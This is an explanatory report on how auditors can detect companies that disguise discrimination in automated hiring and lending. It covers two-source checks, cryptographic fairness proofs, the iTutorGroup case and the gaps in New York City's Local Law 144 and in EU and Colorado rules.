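The experiments assume that the company receives all the cases at once and recognises them as the auditor's. This is the worst case for the auditor, but it is realistic where audits have to be announced in advance. An auditor who can send questions one at a time among ordinary applications is harder to deceive. Measuring more than demographic parity also helps, because that gap depends only on the decisions and is therefore the easiest to disguise. An auditor who already holds the true outcomes can calculate the equal opportunity gap without collecting more data.

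### What the other checks establish

Private reference cases give only indirect evidence because they show whether the answers are believable, not where they came from. Other checks test for a direct link between the answers the auditor receives and those the public receives.

| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-source audit | Whether the auditor and the public get the same answers | A few hundred comparisons | A view of the service that the company can't tailor to the auditor |
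| Decisions collected from users | What particular people were actually told | Finding participants | People from each group who will share their applications |
| Inspection of the model and training records | What the developer optimised, and how the model treats any case | Months of work, and exposure of trade secrets and personal data | Access, and evidence that the model is the one in use |
| Cryptographic proof | That a stated calculation on a fixed, hidden model gave a stated result | Computing time and specialist engineering | The company's cooperation, and test data it did not know in advance |

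### Comparing two sources

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proposes comparing a company's official audit interface with the website or app that ordinary customers use. It cites the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match its public pages. Such a mismatch may be a technical fault rather than a deception, but an auditor with only one source would miss it.

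The two sources rarely contain identical information. In hiring, for example, the audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public application page takes only a CV, so the auditor has to infer gender from the applicant's first name. The researchers used a rule based on the last letter of French first names, which was right for 94.2% of the people in their data. Even an honest company would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor should flag the company only if there are clearly more.

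They tested the method in a simulation with census income data. The model selected women at 24% of the rate for men, far below the four-fifths threshold, while the simulated audit interface gave answers that looked compliant. They used the smallest amount of falsification that would have let the model pass. With 750 questions in total, using 127 for cross-checks detected the falsification 70% of the time, and using around 340 detected it every time. Each question used for a cross-check leaves one fewer for measuring the gap, so improving detection makes the estimate of the gap less precise.

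The auditor must estimate how often the name rule fails from outside sources, such as a national census. If the company supplies that figure and overstates it, real mismatches will look like ordinary errors. The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor among its customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend separate verdicts on fairness and consistency, because a company can be unfair but honest about it, and unfairness and inconsistency call for different legal responses.

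Customers' own documents can also serve as the second source. Suppose 60 recent applicants give an auditor copies of their applications and decision letters, and the auditor submits the same applications through the lender's official channel. If the lender falsifies 5% of its answers to the auditor, there is a 95% chance of at least one mismatch. Volunteers are rarely typical of all applicants, so their letters are a poor basis for measuring a gap between groups. The letters are better suited to a consistency check, as long as the volunteers include people whose answers the lender would have had reason to change. The auditor also needs the date of each letter, since the lender may have updated its model after sending it.

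### Looking inside the company

An auditor with the model and its training records can run any case through the model and see what its developer was optimising. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) argue in *OATH* that companies do not allow this in practice. Such access would give away trade secrets, and in fields such as medicine, privacy law may forbid sharing the training data.

American bank supervision seems to be an exception, since regulators with enough authority over an industry can get inside access. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) says that banks send examiners reports on how they validated their models, and that it is not unusual for these to include the model weights and validation data. Preparing and reviewing this material can take about three months, and each additional reader could leak the model or customers' financial records.

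Having a copy of a model doesn't prove that customers' decisions came from it. The auditor can check by taking a random sample of the decisions customers received, running the same applications through the copy, and comparing the results. If all 300 decisions in a sample match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the copy would disagree with fewer than 1% of all decisions.

Secure hardware can reduce the exposure. The bank runs an agreed test inside a sealed part of a processor, which signs a record that it ran that test. The examiner never handles the model or the data, and the test runs almost as fast as usual. But the examiner has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Uddin and colleagues also note that researchers have found serious flaws in such hardware, including those exploited by the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's version.

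### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography can provide some of the same assurance without requiring trust in a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the model. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the company can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. The company then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that a stated calculation on the committed model gave a stated result, without revealing anything else. It can also prove that a particular customer's decision came from that model. If the company gives such proofs to both customers and the auditor, it can't use different models for the two or secretly change the model after the audit.

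The available systems prove different things. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) proves that a company trained a decision tree with a procedure designed to limit the gap between groups. It certifies the training because the result of a fairness test can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) gives each customer a certificate that states a distance. As long as the customer's other details change by less than that distance, changing their race or sex would not change the decision. This guarantee covers one person and does not limit that gap. A model that relies on a proxy for race could still receive good certificates, because the proxy counts as one of the other details.

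OATH, the system by Franzese and colleagues, measures the gap among a company's real customers. It works in three stages:

1. The company commits to its model and proves that the gap is within the limit on a data set, which it may choose itself.
2. Each customer who receives a decision sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the application and the answer, which reveals neither.
3. The company later proves how large the gap was among all these customers. The auditor picks some at random from each group, and for each one the company proves that the answer came from the committed model and that the record matches the fingerprint.

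A flattering choice of data in the first stage does the company little good, because the third stage uses the applications it actually received. If the company cheats and misstates the gap by ε, the auditor's chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

where ν is the number of customers checked in each group. Checking 119 per group gives at least a 95% chance of catching a misstatement of 5 percentage points, and checking 598 does the same for 1 point. These numbers stay the same however many customers the company has. The method does need customers to take part, and it assumes that the company neither colludes with them nor invents fake ones.

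*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof that derives a fairness score from the model's hidden weights and summary statistics about the population, without running the model on individual cases. A census bureau may already publish these statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. The score limits how large the gap between groups can be in any population with the same statistics. The actual gap can be well below this limit, so a fair model might fail to get a good score.

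### Speed and model size

| System | Size of model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Decision trees | Under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | Very small neural networks | 1.17 minutes per customer on average, on German credit data |
| OATH | Up to 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per customer at the largest size (estimate) |
| FairZK | Up to 47 million parameters | 343 seconds in total at the largest size |

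These times are not directly comparable. FairProof needs a new proof for every customer, and Franzese and colleagues put the time at about four minutes each for a network with only 130 parameters. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so faster computers alone will not make it practical for large models.

The figure for OATH is an average over all customers, although the company proves only a sample of the answers individually, so the total can be large. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would take 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. OATH is already practical for logistic regression. An audit with 7,600 individual checks took about 83 minutes on a laptop, and customers waited about a quarter of a second for each answer.

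FairZK is much faster for large networks because it doesn't have to prove individual decisions. But a network with 47 million parameters is still small compared with a modern language model, which can have many billions. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take more than ten days.

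A 2026 study by Uddin and colleagues is closer to what lenders use. It tested a proof of the demographic parity gap on real American mortgage applications from 2022. The 32,768 applications were divided into 32 batches, each of which took less than four seconds to prove. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full held-out data. The prototype covers one kind of model and doesn't yet support gradient-boosted trees.

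*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) provides a proof of correct training for XGBoost, a popular program for building such trees. The proof shows that the company followed the training procedure on a data set it had committed to, without revealing the data or the model. This is useful because Godinot and colleagues found these trees among the hardest models to audit by asking questions. But correct training on biased records can still produce a wide gap, so an auditor would need a fairness proof as well.

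### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a model is fair on one data set does not guarantee that it is fair to other people. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that knows the audit data in advance can obtain a valid proof for a model that is unfair to new applicants. The paper reviewed nine proof systems and found six at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT. FairProof and OATH were not vulnerable because they work with the cases customers submit.

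The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases at random. For an audit of accuracy, Luck and colleagues calculate that if a model passes on 10,000 cases, its true error rate is almost certainly within 4 percentage points of the limit. Narrowing this to 2 points takes 40,000 cases. An auditor who reuses old cases loses this protection, because the company may have seen them.

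Collecting fresh cases remains the main expense even when the company does most of the computing. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method in which the company evaluates the cases and the auditor rechecks only a few. Leaving aside constant factors, detecting a discrepancy of 5 percentage points takes about 400 fresh cases, of which the auditor rechecks about 20. For 1 point, the numbers are about 10,000 and 100. The paper also proves that no method of this kind can generally work with far fewer fresh cases unless the auditor can generate artificial ones. The method saves the most when cases are cheap to collect but an expert has to judge each answer.

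A flawless proof can also certify the wrong figure if the records behind it are wrong. While preparing their mortgage data, Uddin and colleagues found that the software had treated a placeholder code as a real value, which distorted the gap. They now publish their data-cleaning rules so that an examiner can check them. Cryptography can't show that an applicant recorded as a defaulter really defaulted, or that the company included every application it received.

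A proof also cannot show that the company chose the right property to prove. With a model like the one Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained, a company could truthfully prove that the demographic parity gap is small and never mention a wide equal opportunity gap.

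## Has deliberate disparity been found in deployed systems, and who must audit?

It is hard to establish whether any company has used a reversed fairness constraint on real applicants. The clearest evidence would be the model's training objective, which companies rarely show to outsiders unless a law, a lawsuit or a regulator makes them. The nearest real cases are simpler and involve either a fixed rule against one group or data and test results that misled the people checking them.

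### Software that rejected older applicants

iTutorGroup hired Americans to tutor people in China online. The EEOC sued the company in May 2022. As Norton Rose Fulbright summarises the claim, iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

According to HR Dive, the complaint cited an applicant who applied with her real birth date and received an immediate rejection. About a day later, she sent the same application with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

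The EEOC said that iTutorGroup rejected more than 200 people this way. The company denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the EEOC, the company had by then stopped hiring tutors in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes the case as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring, although software can apply an age limit without AI.

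A reversed constraint would have been harder to catch this way. The applicant changed the birth date, which the software used, and the decision changed. If the software had instead relied on weak proxies for age, such as job history and email provider, a new birth date would have made no difference, and only a comparison of selection rates across many applicants would have shown the gap.

### Misleading data and a rigged test

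Facebook, now Meta, gave academics a large data set on what its users shared. In 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had found the omission by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. The company blamed a technical error. In 2024, other researchers reported that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed algorithm during a study of the 2020 American election, so the results may not describe the feed that people normally saw. Neither case involved a gap between protected groups or proves an intent to deceive.

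In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. An auditor who collects decision letters from real applicants uses the same approach.

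### Intent and impact need different evidence

To prove disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, a claimant in the United States must show that a company treated people worse because of a protected trait. The evidence can be two applications that differ only in birth date, an internal email, or a line of code. A disparate impact claim requires statistics showing that a practice excludes more of one group, but not proof of intent. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, distinguishes the iTutorGroup case from typical disparate impact because the software screened out every older applicant.

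A reversed constraint would count as intentional even if the finished model never received anyone's race or age. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court said that intent means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A lender that sets its training program to maximise the gap between groups acts because of the harm, while one that picks its most accurate model and tolerates a wide gap acts in spite of it.

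The two lenders could make identical decisions, so a claimant would need training records, or testimony from someone who was there, to tell them apart. But the claimant usually needs statistics showing a gap first, because without them the claimant has little reason to ask for those records and a court has little reason to order their release.

### What New York City requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The requirement took effect in July 2023.

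The city's rules bar anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The employer must publish these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, every ratio by sex or race alone is at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. That group had 17 applicants, of whom 7 were selected, and one more selection would have raised its ratio to 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the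 group's size and selection rate.

For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a very wide gap. Suppose an employer interviews the 100 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Scored above the median | 250 | 250 |
| Interviewed | 90 | 10 |

The published ratio would be 1.00, even though group B's interview rate is one-ninth of group A's. A modeller who applied a reversed constraint to the top of the ranking could produce this pattern and still comply with the law.

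Pooled data could also hide one employer's misuse of a tool from an audit. The auditor must normally use historical data from the tool's real use, but employers may pool their data on the same tool, as long as each one contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's settings give selection rates of 53% and 36% for two groups of 200 applicants, a ratio of 0.68. If other employers add 1,800 applicants to each group, with a 50% selection rate in both, the pooled ratio is 0.97. Pooling would not hide a reversed constraint built into the vendor's model for every customer.

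If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where the test data came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it. Under the rules, auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what further evidence to collect, so they can comply without asking what the developer optimised.

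The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.68 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require audits to measure accuracy or equal opportunity. It covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit under it would not have tested for iTutorGroup's alleged age limits.

### Few employers published audits

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 5% had posted an audit. The sample was mainly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

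The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check whether it does, and the researchers called the resulting uncertainty "null compliance".

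Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers could choose what to reveal. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

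In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier study may come from how each study counted low ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, as the city's example does. If each ratio independently had the 2.3% chance of being low implied by the earlier figures, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

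Many of these audits were hard to interpret because information was missing. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, which gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

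Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool being audited. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores and another whose data produced the same selection rate for every group. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but a company that wanted to conceal a reversed constraint would have reason to use it.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found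 at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Enforcement may now become stricter, although the evidence so far is of greater capacity rather than actual cases. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

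The penalties are small for a large company. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations would cost at most about $547,500. An employer whose audit shows a low ratio may pay far more if publishing that ratio leads to a discrimination lawsuit.

### The law elsewhere in late 2026

Outside New York City, the main laws rely more on a company's own checks or on complaints after the harm.

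| Law | Who tests the model | Required measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires | Impact ratios by sex and race |
| EU AI Act | Usually the company that supplies the system | Left to the company |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Nobody | None |
| US federal discrimination law | Claimants and agencies, after a complaint | None in advance |

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppliers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, try to reduce them, and test the system against measures they defined beforehand. Suppliers of these systems generally certify their own compliance, without an outside body. The Act sets no limit on gaps between groups, so a supplier could choose a measure on which its system does well. *Disclosure and Evaluation as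 Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act's high-risk criteria for emphasising health and safety more than bias.

The Act requires suppliers to state in their technical documents what they designed a system to optimise. A supplier that had maximised a gap between groups would have to disclose that or falsify the record. Authorities can demand these documents and the training data, and can arrange technical tests if the documents are not enough. The Act therefore gives investigators the means to expose a reversed constraint, but doesn't guarantee an investigation.

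These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems. EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026 (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a less strict replacement for the state's first AI act, adopted in 2024. The first act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Davis Polk (2026) reports that the new act drops all three requirements and focuses on telling people about automated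 decisions that go against them.

The new act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules in August and took comments until October 26. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) gave companies 60 days to correct a violation, where possible, before the state could sue, and created no new right for individuals to sue. The paperwork the act requires is its only means of detecting a reversed constraint. A notice could still prompt a rejected applicant to complain, but one person's rejection is almost no evidence of a gap between groups.

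No general federal law requires employers to have their hiring models audited. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, and the Justice Department and the EEOC have since moved against the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order can't abolish it, and workers can still sue. Intentional discrimination, including a reversed constraint, also remains illegal. But if agencies stop investigating unexplained gaps, they are less likely to discover gaps that were created intentionally.

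### The dispute over mandatory audits

Businesses object to the cost of compliance and to how quickly rules take effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado's officials had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Colorado's act doesn't require a bias audit, so businesses would object more strongly to a law that did.

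An audit's cost depends heavily on what it includes. An employer that already records each applicant's group and outcome can compare selection rates cheaply. Inspecting a model and its training records costs much more, so a regulator could reserve that for companies whose rates show an unexplained gap. Raman and colleagues favour tailoring duties to avoid overburdening companies with fewer resources.

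Local Law 144 also exposes employers to legal liability, because it makes them publish evidence that others can use against them. The employers that comply most honestly therefore take the greatest risk. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for employers that comply with such a law. A safe harbour would probably encourage more employers to publish, but it could also protect a company that had widened its gap on purpose. To prevent that, it would have to exclude intentional discrimination and require employers to correct what the audit found.

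Privacy is a harder problem, because an auditor can't measure a gap without knowing people's groups, and many applicants prefer not to give their race or sex. Forcing them to answer would be intrusive. A company can keep voluntary answers away from decision-makers and give the auditor only counts, or use the cryptographic proofs described earlier. The EU AI Act allows suppliers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. These measures don't recover the data of people who decline to answer, so an audit should also report how much the missing answers could change its result.

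Other critics argue that weak audits are worse than none, because they let companies advertise a clean result. Gerchick and colleagues describe one vendor that wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although its public report did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. They also describe an auditor that passed tools for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

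Gerchick and colleagues want stronger requirements for employers, who would have to submit audits to the enforcement agency and preserve old audits when they post new ones. The agency would keep all submitted audits on a public website. Each audit would have to identify the version of the tool and the period its data cover, and test for bias against more groups than the law now lists. These changes would make it harder to withdraw an unwelcome result or swap models unnoticed.

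To catch a careful modeller who had reversed a fairness constraint, the law would also have to require ratios at the cut-off the employer actually uses. It would have to make companies keep their training objectives, too, and hand them over when an audit finds a gap the companies can't explain.
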